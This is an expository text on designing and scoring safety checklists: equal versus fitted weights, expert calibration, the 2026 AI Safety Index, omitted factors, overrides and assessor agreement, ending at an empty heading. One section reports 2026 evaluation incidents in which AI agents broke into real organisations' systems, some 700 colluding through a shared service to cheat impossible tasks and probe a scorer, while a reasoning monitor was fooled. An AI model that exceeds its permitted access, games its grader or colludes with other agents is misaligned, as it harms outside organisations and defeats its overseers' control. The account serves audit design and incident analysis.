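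These weights favour paperwork over practice. A mine with excellent procedures that everyone ignored could lose all 40 points for compliance but keep the 260. Even if an auditor looked harder than those at Buncefield and found the problem, the total would change little. The system's star ratings also had little or no relation to deaths.

Other designers have said a little more about the basis for their scoring. Diekemper and Spartz wrote that theirs came from an "in-depth analysis of past occurrences", but did not publish the analysis. CHASE, a British family of audits, based its weights on how important each element was in the regulations and how dangerous each hazard would be if nobody controlled it, so a critic can at least dispute the reasoning.

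Bigelow and Robson suggest building a database of audit scores and safety outcomes that designers could use to fit weights. This would be better than guessing, but fitted weights may add less than expected.

### When equal weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for simple weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A weighted sum is a "proper" linear model if its weights are fitted to past outcomes, and an "improper" one if they are set some other way, such as by making them all equal.

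In one of Dawes's examples, human judges predicted the first-year grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten measures of each student's background, aptitude and personality. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A sum that counted all ten measures equally reached 0.60, and fitted weights reached 0.57 on students left out of the fitting.

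Equal weights can outperform fitted ones because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, especially when it is small. When the measures tend to rise and fall together, most sensible sets of weights also produce much the same ranking. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and knowing which direction is better, but bad at combining the information in their heads. For a checklist, this suggests that designers should spend more time choosing the factors than arguing over whether one should have a weight of 0.15 or 0.20.

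This result has limits that often affect safety audits. Dawes put the measures on a common scale before adding them, and knew whether a higher value was good or bad. Equal weights do worse when one factor matters far more than the rest, or when a good score on one factor tends to come with a bad score on another. They also do badly when the list contains padding. If the hospital's designer added five items about paperwork, equal weights would cut clinician review from a fifth of the total to a tenth.

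Most importantly, Dawes was asking how well a sum predicts an outcome across many cases, while an auditor has to judge one case, often against a pass mark. A single broken safeguard may be enough to cause harm. Equal weights give the hospital 74, its highest total. Without outcome data, a sensible default would be roughly equal weights, no duplicate items, and minimum scores for the critical ones.

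### Weighting the experts

"Expert-weighted" can also mean that some experts' judgements count more than others'. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can accurately judge their own uncertainty.

The analyst asks each expert questions from the expert's own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, an even chance that it is above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the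 middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. An expert is badly overconfident if ten of the 20 true values fall below the low figure or above the high one.

The model scores each expert on this calibration and on how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can avoid surprises by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

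Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the approach on 33 studies in a 2017 paper. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked the results on the others. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a combined score for accuracy and precision. This is good evidence for the method, but one of its inventors produced it, and it concerns quantities that have true values.

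Most checklist scores have no true value to compare with, so the model cannot directly measure which auditor scores better. An audit team could still use part of the idea. Before planting wrong doses in ten test drafts, it could ask each auditor to estimate, with a range, how many the doctors will catch. After enough such questions, the team would know whose confidence to trust on matters of fact, though not whose opinion to trust on how much clinician review should count.

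### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves most of the weighting to a panel. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of the Index graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. They organized the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven independent experts on AI and its governance. Each expert gave every company a letter grade, but only in the domains that matched their expertise. The grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points) and are meant to reflect absolute standards rather than a ranking.

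No fixed weights apply within a domain. In risk assessment, for example, one reviewer might care most about outside testing before a model's release, and another about rewards for people who report flaws. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains to get an overall score:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
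|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
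| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety here means readiness for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, but the institute's own panel assigned the grades.

Reviewers can choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, but each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, one on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

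Averaging also lets a company offset a low grade in one domain with a high grade in another, as Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. If the Index required at least a D for existential safety, six of the nine companies would fail.

Reweighting the domain letter grades could produce ties among the top four companies but could not reverse their order, because in every domain Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. The ranking is less solid lower down, where Z.ai finishes 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud even though Alibaba Cloud's grades are as good or better in every domain. That lead must come from decimals that the letter grades don't show, and it is too small to mean anything.

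### Should reviewers choose their own weights?

The main argument for discretion is that an indicator's importance can depend on the others. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The policy would still earn points in a fixed weighted sum, but a reviewer with discretion can decide that it is worth little if staff are afraid to use it. The reviewer can also treat one terrible failing as decisive, much as a floor would, even if the designer did not foresee it. Companies also cannot aim for the indicators with the most points if no points have been assigned to them.

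Without fixed weights, readers cannot trace a grade back to its causes, especially since the institute keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C in this one. Its conduct may have worsened, but the institute had also added two indicators to the current harms domain and a new member to the panel, and the returning reviewers were free to change their emphasis. Fixed weights would let anyone work out how much of the fall came from the new indicators.

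Discretion also makes it easy for a reviewer to form a general opinion of a company first and then, perhaps without noticing, stress whatever supports it. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their emphasis and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

Letting reviewers choose their own weights seems defensible in a public comparison of companies that disclose very different amounts, but it is harder to justify in the audit of a single deployment. The hospital needs to know what to fix, and next year's auditor, who may be someone else, needs to tell whether the deployment has improved. Even a panel that wants discretion could ask each reviewer to write down rough weights before seeing the evidence, and publish them without names. If two reviewers then gave the same company a B and a D, readers could check whether different priorities explained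 the gap.

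## Influences the checklist did not anticipate

Anchors and weights help only with factors on the checklist. An unanticipated influence affects safety but has no item on the checklist, so it doesn't change the score. Suppose the hospital installs a new patient-record system that cuts off long allergy lists before the assistant can read them. The weighted total stays at 66.75, even though patients start going home with summaries that omit a dangerous allergy.

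### Three kinds of gap

The record system is an omitted factor, meaning that nobody thought of it when writing the list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people judge risks, gives the pesticide DDT as an example. Farmers and governments were using it widely before scientists had considered its side effects.

A listed factor can also have effects its designer did not foresee. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. Slovic and colleagues report that the damage per flood grew so much that average yearly losses were higher than before the dams. Similarly, the periodic tests at Buncefield could leave the overfill switch disabled. At the hospital, the vendor might ask for the 400 test cases and tune the next version on them. The assistant would then do better on the test than on new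 patients.

Listed factors can also interact. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling the reactor's safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An auditor who scored each system separately could have given all five good marks. The hospital's software might log doctors out of the patient record after two minutes. This would earn marks for access control, but it might also be why doctors sign drafts in the evening without opening the record.

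Once somebody notices an omitted factor, the designer can add an item for it. Interactions between factors are harder to cover because there are so many. The hospital's five factors make 10 pairs, and SaferAI's 65 criteria make 2,080, not counting combinations of three or more.

### What people do with "all other problems"

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether experts allow for gaps in a list, especially when warned that it is incomplete. They used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, and those into causes of their own. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

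One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. A student who noticed the missing branches should have added their share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

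| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

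People reassigned most of the omitted branches' share of failures to the branches they could still see. For example, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery when shown the full tree, and 43% when the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%, so Slovic and colleagues seem harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but the later *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. The experiments show that the groups' answers don't fit together, which is damaging in itself, but they have no record of real breakdowns to show which group was closest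 to the truth.

The error has at least three possible explanations. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see. Or they may reasonably trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations by varying how credible the tree's source seemed and by observing how people thought up causes and sorted them into categories. The main cause was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Ambiguous categories made the error worse, but trust in the designer explained none of it. Auditors therefore probably need help thinking of what a checklist omits, not just a warning that it is incomplete.

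In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. If auditors react the same way, a shorter checklist will make a deployment look safer.

Omissions from a checklist matter most when the score is very good. Slovic and colleagues quote John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who argued that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis makes a tiny calculated risk of accident meaningless. Suppose an excellent checklist score implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, but there is a 1% chance that the list omits something that would raise the risk to 1 in 100. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000. Half of that risk comes from the possible omission, and improving the listed factors would not reduce that half.

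### An "other" item or an open question

The easiest remedy is to add an item called "other risks" and let the auditor score it. The fault-tree experiments suggest that auditors will usually be too generous. Suppose the item carries 10% of the hospital's total and the auditor gives it 90 because they cannot think of any other risks. The total rises from 66.75 to about 69. If a designer does include such an item, it would be better to let it only lower the total.

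An open question is more promising, such as "What could hurt a patient here that this checklist would miss?" Since availability seems to be the main problem, the auditor could ask nurses, doctors and technical staff separately, before any of them have seen the list. The auditor could then prompt them with kinds of problem that experts tend to overlook. Slovic and colleagues list six, including slow cumulative harm, people's reactions to a safety measure, and a single cause that disables several safeguards. The prompts can be short, because people in the fault-tree research who saw only a branch's name could judge how troublesome it would look in full detail.

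The wording can still distort the answers. People judged the same set of problems to cause about 30% more failures when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Talking about a remote danger can also make it seem more likely, so staff may spend the meeting on a vivid story about hackers and overlook problems with the allergy list. The answers are also hard to compare between hospitals or from year to year. It seems best to leave them out of the total and investigate each one.

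### Overrides and the broken leg

An assessor overrides a checklist by departing from its computed score because of something the checklist does not capture. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for allowing overrides in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be unreasonable to stick with the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare.

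The broken-leg example is convincing because the injury is a plain fact and will almost certainly prevent a trip to the cinema. Meehl thought that cases this clear were uncommon in psychologists' work, and that people who overrode a formula whenever they felt they had a good reason would often do worse than the formula. At the hospital, discovering that the assistant had been mixing up two patients' records since Tuesday would be clear enough to justify overriding the checklist, but an auditor's feeling that the staff seem careless would not.

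Criminal justice is a good test of overrides because many prison and probation services use a scored checklist to predict reoffending, let staff change the result, and later find out who reoffended. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied overrides among offenders in Ontario. Staff often used them to raise the risk level of sexual offenders, and the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original scores. Guay and Parent reached a similar conclusion in Quebec in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018).

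These results don't rule out overrides in safety audits. An average over all overrides can hide a few excellent ones, and closer supervision of people whom staff had moved to a higher risk level may have prevented some of the predicted crimes. More importantly, researchers had tested those offender checklists against real outcomes. Few safety checklists have been tested this way, so an auditor who overrides one gives up less proven accuracy. But the offender studies are evidence against the idea that cautious overrides are harmless, since most of the overrides in Ontario erred on the side of caution.

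Dawes found that experts are better at choosing which information to look at than at combining it, which suggests a compromise. The auditor could name the new fact and explain how it could cause harm, then choose from a short list of fixed consequences, such as suspending the assistant until the hospital has fixed the fault. The auditor could not change the total from 67 to 52 on intuition. The report would show the original total next to the override. The designer could also use a record of overrides to see which new items the checklist needs.

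### Scoring the search for new risks

A checklist cannot list risks nobody has thought of, but it can include an item on whether the organisation looks for them. SaferAI has such a criterion for AI developers, and all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on it. According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions possible tests for "emerging risks". No company commits to a process for discovering new categories of risk. All of them also score 10% or less for using red-teaming results to update their models of how harm could happen.

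Some companies may do more than their frameworks promise. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether it was an ongoing practice or a finished experiment. Scores on this item are also so uniformly low that they show an industry-wide weakness but barely distinguish one company from another.

If the item became important, companies could also earn marks for holding monthly meetings where nobody ever found a new risk. An empty list could mean that there were no new risks or that nobody looked properly. An auditor could instead ask which risks the organisation had found in the past year and what it had changed as a result. The hospital could also test its search directly by having a technician, with the auditor's agreement, cut off the allergy lists in some practice records and see whether anyone noticed.

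### Revising the list after an incident

Most checklists improve by adding items after something goes wrong. The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index kept 35 earlier indicators and added two. One covers publicly reported safety incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded. The other covers military use, including policies and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, and the use of AI to choose targets in the American military campaign against Iran. The two indicators were added after people had died, and they seem overdue.

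The additions make editions harder to compare, and the institute says comparison is one reason it keeps its indicators largely stable. The domain for current harms went from seven indicators to nine. With equal weights, each old indicator's share of the domain would fall from 14% to 11%, and a company with a bad military record could lose marks without having changed anything since the previous edition. One solution is to publish two totals for one edition, with and without the new items. The Index can't do this because it gives only one grade per domain, but SaferAI can because it scores every criterion. SaferAI also keeps its criteria fixed, although its ratings stopped being comparable with those from 2024 when it stopped scoring companies' other public documents.

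A checklist designer could also learn the wrong lesson from an incident. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators of AI incidents to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. In the meantime, the designer could add a provisional item and review it once the causes are clearer.

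### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, so they leave out some of the safeguards that released models have. The model is supposed to attack only an invented target inside a closed test environment.

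OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The models were told in their test instructions that they had no internet access, but the environments, all built by the same outside partner, had a live connection. Neither Anthropic nor the partner had realised this, and the affected organisations that Anthropic reached before its announcement had not noticed the intrusions either.

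Published checklists had little that would have covered the open connection. These are the closest items:

| Published item | Would it have covered the open connection? |
|---|---|
| Index: tests for dangerous capabilities | No. It rewards companies for running tests like these |
| Index: outside testing before release | No. It rewards companies for giving outsiders access, and the fault was in an outsider's test environment |
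| Index: internal monitoring and control | Perhaps, but its subject is a company's internal use of its models |
| Index: major incidents and response | Only after the harm, and the Summer 2026 evidence ended in June |
| SaferAI: containment measures | Not as defined. The aim is to stop anyone stealing the model and to stop the model copying itself out |

Anthropic would have earned credit on two of these items for the activity that went wrong. That doesn't make them bad items, since a company that never tests for hacking ability takes a different risk. But they count testing only as a safeguard, when it can also be dangerous.

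Even a checklist item on whether the test environment was cut off from the internet might not have helped. Anthropic and its partner would both have answered yes, and the written instructions would have supported that answer. Reading a sample of the records would probably have failed too, because a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. To find out, someone would have had to try to reach an outside website from inside the environment, which takes about a minute.

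Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, sets out practices that could serve as checklist items. Testers should verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. They should also phrase limits as instructions, because "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left the connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and could mislead the model about whether its targets are real. The company admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

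METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI case, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents cooperated to reach milestones that none could have reached alone.

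The attack arose from an interaction between ordinary parts. The shared service had a legitimate purpose, and a faulty task in a test is usually just a nuisance. The agents also believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents' belief in a safeguard that did not exist therefore helped to cause the attack, and it is hard to imagine a checklist that would cover such a belief.

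Checking the network settings might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's other practices would have had a better chance. Confirming that the tasks had solutions would have removed a common reason for cheating, and allowing no outside connection except to the model would have ruled out the shared service. But Anthropic wrote the practices after both companies' incidents, so this is not a fair test of whether anyone could have thought of them in advance.

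### How the remedies would have done

An "other risks" item would probably have received a good score at either company. In its July report, Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional scenarios may look low-risk. Managers might have answered an open question with the same reassurance, though an engineer who had worked with the partner's test environments might have mentioned the network settings.

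A model attacking a real company would have fully justified an override, since it is as clear an exception as a broken leg. But an auditor has to know about the attack to override the score, and nobody had looked at the right records. Anthropic searched for this specific problem only because a competitor had published an incident of its own. It found three incidents within two days but still missed the one from January. A commitment to review old records whenever another company reports a new kind of failure might therefore be one of the more useful things for an auditor to score.

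Designers who revise a checklist after an incident risk settling on a cause too early. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It changed that judgment in a deeper assessment published in September, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. A designer who revised a checklist in July might have added only an item on network settings.

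Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The company also ran its new monitoring tools on the old records. Tools that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. An auditor who recorded only that such a monitor existed would have given full marks for presence. Anthropic says its testing now covers these incidents but expects other gaps remain.

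## Whether assessors agree: measures and results from industrial audits

Even a checklist with the right items, anchors and weights is of little use if the score depends on who fills it in. Researchers can test for this by having two or more assessors score the same site independently and comparing the results. They have rarely done so, and the results are mostly discouraging. The choice of statistic also matters, because the same two score sheets can show close agreement on one measure and agreement no better than chance on another.

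### Percentage agreement and weighted kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two assessors gave the same score. In one of Kuusisto's audits, at a factory in Kentucky, he and the company's own evaluator each rated 30 activities from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), using a slightly updated version of Diekemper and Spartz's checklist. This table shows how many activities received each pair of scores:

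| Kuusisto's score | Evaluator gave 1 | Evaluator gave 2 | Evaluator gave 3 | Evaluator gave 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 18 | 7 | 30 |

The two assessors gave the same score to 13 of the 30 activities (43%). But both mostly gave 3s and 4s, so they would often have matched by chance. If the evaluator's scores had been shuffled at random among the activities, the two would still have matched on about 35%. A looser standard makes the problem worse. Their scores were within one point of each other on 26 activities (87%), but shuffled scores would have reached 85%.

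Weighted kappa corrects for this luck and also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one assessor scored i and the other scored j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each assessor used each score. The penalty wᵢⱼ is zero when the scores match and grows with the gap between them. In linear weighting, the simplest version, the penalty equals the gap. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

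For the Kentucky factory, the calculation has three steps:

1. **Observed gap.** The scores were one point apart on 13 activities and two points apart on 4. That makes 21 points over 30 activities, an average of 0.70.
2. **Gap expected by chance.** Pair each of Kuusisto's 30 scores with each of the evaluator's 30, which makes 900 pairs. Each of Kuusisto's 4s is one point from the evaluator's eighteen 3s, two points from the four 2s and three points from the single 1, for a total of 29 points. His fourteen 4s therefore contribute 406 points. His 3s contribute 143, his 2s 132 and his single 1 another 61. The total is 742, and the average is 742/900, or 0.82.
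3. **Kappa.** 1 − 0.70/0.82 = 0.15.

The two assessors therefore disagreed only 15% less than they would have by chance. Kuusisto squared the gaps, which gives large ones more weight, and got a kappa of 0.205. Both versions are common, so a reader comparing two kappas should check that the researchers used the same one.

### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

Some researchers report an ordinary correlation instead, which can be even more misleading. It measures whether two assessors' scores rise and fall together, not whether the scores are the same. Suppose one auditor gives five hospitals 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and another gives the same hospitals 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 60 the first auditor passes four hospitals and the second passes two.

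The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

ICC = variance between sites / (variance between sites + variance between assessors + leftover error)

In the example, the variance between hospitals is 250, the variance between auditors is 200, and there is no leftover error, so the ICC is 250/450, or 0.56. Some versions of the ICC leave out the variance between auditors and would give these two an ICC of 1. Those versions are fine for ranking hospitals that the same auditor has scored, but not for applying a pass mark.

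The ICC also depends on how much the sites differ. Suppose an auditor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the hospitals' true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the ICC is 400/425, or 0.94. If their standard deviation is only 5, the ICC falls to 0.50, although the auditor is just as accurate. Kappa also depends on how much the sites differ, and when it weights disagreements by the square of the gap between scores, it nearly equals the ICC. For the Kentucky factory, the ICC is 0.21 if the 30 activities are treated as the things scored.

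Another American factory in Kuusisto's study is an extreme case. The evaluator, an experienced safety expert who had overseen a dramatic fall in the accident rate, gave every activity a 4. Kuusisto gave 24 activities a 4 and the other six a 3. They agreed on 80% of the activities, but kappa was exactly zero. Both figures are correct. The two agreed that the factory was good, but the evaluator's scores contain no information about which activities were weaker, which a manager would need to know to improve anything.

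### Kuusisto's eleven companies

Kuusisto compared assessors in eleven companies. At six American factories, he compared his scores with those of company staff, and at three Finnish companies, with those of students who had specialised in safety engineering. He then wrote his own checklist, MISHA, and tested two versions of it at two more Finnish companies.

| Checklist and assessors | Comparisons | Weighted kappa (squared gaps) |
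|---|---|---|
| Diekemper and Spartz, Kuusisto and American company staff | 6 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Diekemper and Spartz, Kuusisto and Finnish students | 19 | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| MISHA, first version, Kuusisto and company staff | 4 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| MISHA, final version, Kuusisto and company staff | 4 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

Researchers who study people often want a coefficient of at least 0.70, according to Bigelow and Robson. None of the company staff reached that level with either checklist. The students' median was 0.60, and six of the 19 comparisons were above 0.70.

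The lowest American result came from a factory whose safety director had been in the job for six months. The director's scores averaged 1.6 and Kuusisto's averaged 3.4. Their scores matched on only two of the 30 activities, and Kuusisto had no chance to find out why.

The disagreements at the largest factory, which had almost 3,000 employees, are easier to explain. Kuusisto spent about three hours on the interview and saw only some of the production areas. He gave the investigation of near-accidents a 3 because the company had written instructions for it. The evaluator gave it a 1 because nobody investigated them in practice. The difference between presence and quality matters here too, since Kuusisto, as an outsider, seems to have scored the written instructions.

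The students did better, but they had just taken a course in safety management, knew Finnish law, and scored the companies at the same time as Kuusisto, from the same information. The shared information matters a great deal, because two visitors who hear the same three-hour interview can agree closely even if the interview misses half of what goes on at the site. The American evaluators had worked at their factories, so some of their disagreement with Kuusisto probably reflected knowledge he lacked.

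Even when the students agreed with each other, they did not always agree with their more experienced colleague. At the smallest Finnish company, Kuusisto gave the use of protective equipment a 4, and all six students gave it a 2. Based on the students' scores alone, the item would have looked perfectly reliable.

These kappas measure whether assessors agree about which activities are strong or weak within one company, but a buyer or regulator usually wants to know whether they agree about which company is better. The Finnish scores allow a rough check. Kuusisto's average scores for the three companies were 3.6, 3.1 and 2.8, and the students' averages were 3.5, 2.7 and 2.3, so both put the companies in the same order. Individual students were less dependable, and comparing scores from only a few of them could reverse the order of the lower two companies. When the 30 scores are added without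 weights, for a maximum of 120, the strictest student at the middle company gave it 72, while the two most generous students at the weakest company gave it 76.

### When the totals match and the items don't

Similar totals can hide disagreement about almost everything underneath. In the first test of MISHA, at a Finnish maker of metal products, Kuusisto and four members of staff each scored the same department. His total was 55%:

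| Assessor | Total | Weighted kappa with Kuusisto |
|---|---|---|
| Safety director | 55% | 0.35 |
| Personnel manager | 59% | 0.08 |
| Employees' safety representative | 51% | 0.06 |
| Safety manager | 73% | 0.36 |

The personnel manager's total differed from Kuusisto's by only four points, but the two barely agreed on individual activities. The safety manager's total was 18 points higher than Kuusisto's, but his item scores agreed with Kuusisto's more closely than anyone else's did. Even the safety director, whose total was the same as Kuusisto's, scored the follow-up of accidents and illness at 20%, while Kuusisto scored it at 50%.

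Assessors can agree on the total while disagreeing on the items, because high and low scores cancel out when added. Two auditors could both give the hospital in our example a total of 67 while one thinks its main problem is clinician review and the other thinks it is access control. The board would get the same total from both, but would spend its money on different things depending on which auditor it followed. Anyone testing a checklist should therefore measure agreement on the items as well as on the total.

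Kuusisto rewrote the guidance for each item and tested the new version at a plastics manufacturer with 77 employees. Agreement improved, which suggests the rewriting helped. But as Bigelow and Robson point out, he tried the final version at only one workplace, and agreement seems to vary with the workplace. A plant that small is also easier for everybody to know well.

### Two experts who designed their own checklist

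The most worrying result comes from a 2003 pilot study by Dyjack and colleagues, described by Bigelow and Robson. Two auditors spent a day at each of four workplaces and scored 102 clauses of an American Industrial Hygiene Association checklist from 0 (absent) to 5 (state of the art). Both auditors had doctorates, professional certificates and more than 15 years' experience, and had played a major part in designing the checklist.

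Weighted kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 across the four sites. Ordinary correlations were also low, between about 0.2 and 0.5, so the disagreement was not just due to one auditor being stricter. At one site the auditors' average scores differed by only 0.07 points, but the similar averages again hid disagreement on individual clauses. The auditors' averages for each of the checklist's four sections at each site differed significantly in 7 of the 16 comparisons, by as much as 1.1 points.

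Dyjack and colleagues had expected much better. They suggested that one day was too short, that they had not screened the sites thoroughly beforehand, and that six points were sometimes too many to tell apart. The auditors also couldn't discuss their findings with each other or with the companies, as they would in a normal audit. Those discussions might well have brought the scores closer together, perhaps by correcting mistakes or perhaps because the more confident auditor won, and a reader who sees only a team's agreed score can't tell which happened.

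The study covered only four sites, so it can't show how auditors would perform in general. It is still strong evidence that expertise and a carefully written checklist aren't enough to make assessors agree, since these auditors had more expertise and a better checklist than most companies could get.

### Three studies with better results

Bigelow and Robson also describe three audits of hazardous operations in which the assessors seemed to agree much more closely. None of the researchers reported a formal test of reliability, and each result is weaker than it looks.

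**I-Risk.** Two auditors visited an ammonia storage facility, read company documents and interviewed 22 people. Each then scored 51 topics from 0 to 10. Their scores were identical or one point apart on 85% of the topics, and more than two points apart on only 3%. How much of this agreement could be due to chance depends on how much of the scale they used. If both had spread their scores evenly from 0 to 10, chance would put only 26% within one point. If each had instead scored at random, giving a 7 half the time and a 6 or an 8 a quarter of the time each, 87.5% would be within one point. The true figure for chance is probably between these two, so the auditors may have agreed well, but the 85% does not prove it.

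**SMAS.** Two teams spent five days assessing a marine terminal in California, scoring 140 attributes from 1 to 7. The attributes belonged to seven groups, such as procedures and equipment, and the teams' average scores differed by less than 0.3 points in six of the groups. As in Kuusisto's test of MISHA, such averages can hide disagreement on individual items. The researchers compared the item scores with a random simulation and found 65 exact matches, where chance would produce 42. If those counts cover all 140 attributes, the teams matched on 46% of them, against 30% by chance, which gives an unweighted kappa of only about 0.23. The teams had taken the same training course, and their visits partly overlapped.

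**Dutch maintenance audits.** Two auditors independently examined how eight chemical companies managed the safety of maintenance work, spending one to three days at each. They scored eight aspects from 0 to 3, both for practice and for how systematic the company's approach was, and never differed by more than one point. This is the best of the three results because it covers eight companies and chance would probably have produced some larger gaps. But one point is a third of the scale, and at the Kentucky factory, which also used a four-point scale, agreement within one point meant almost nothing.

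These studies suggest that trained auditors who spend several days on a site seldom reach very different conclusions. They do not show that the auditors could reliably tell a score of 2 from a score of 3, and that one-point difference may decide whether the result is a pass or a failure.

### What seems to raise agreement

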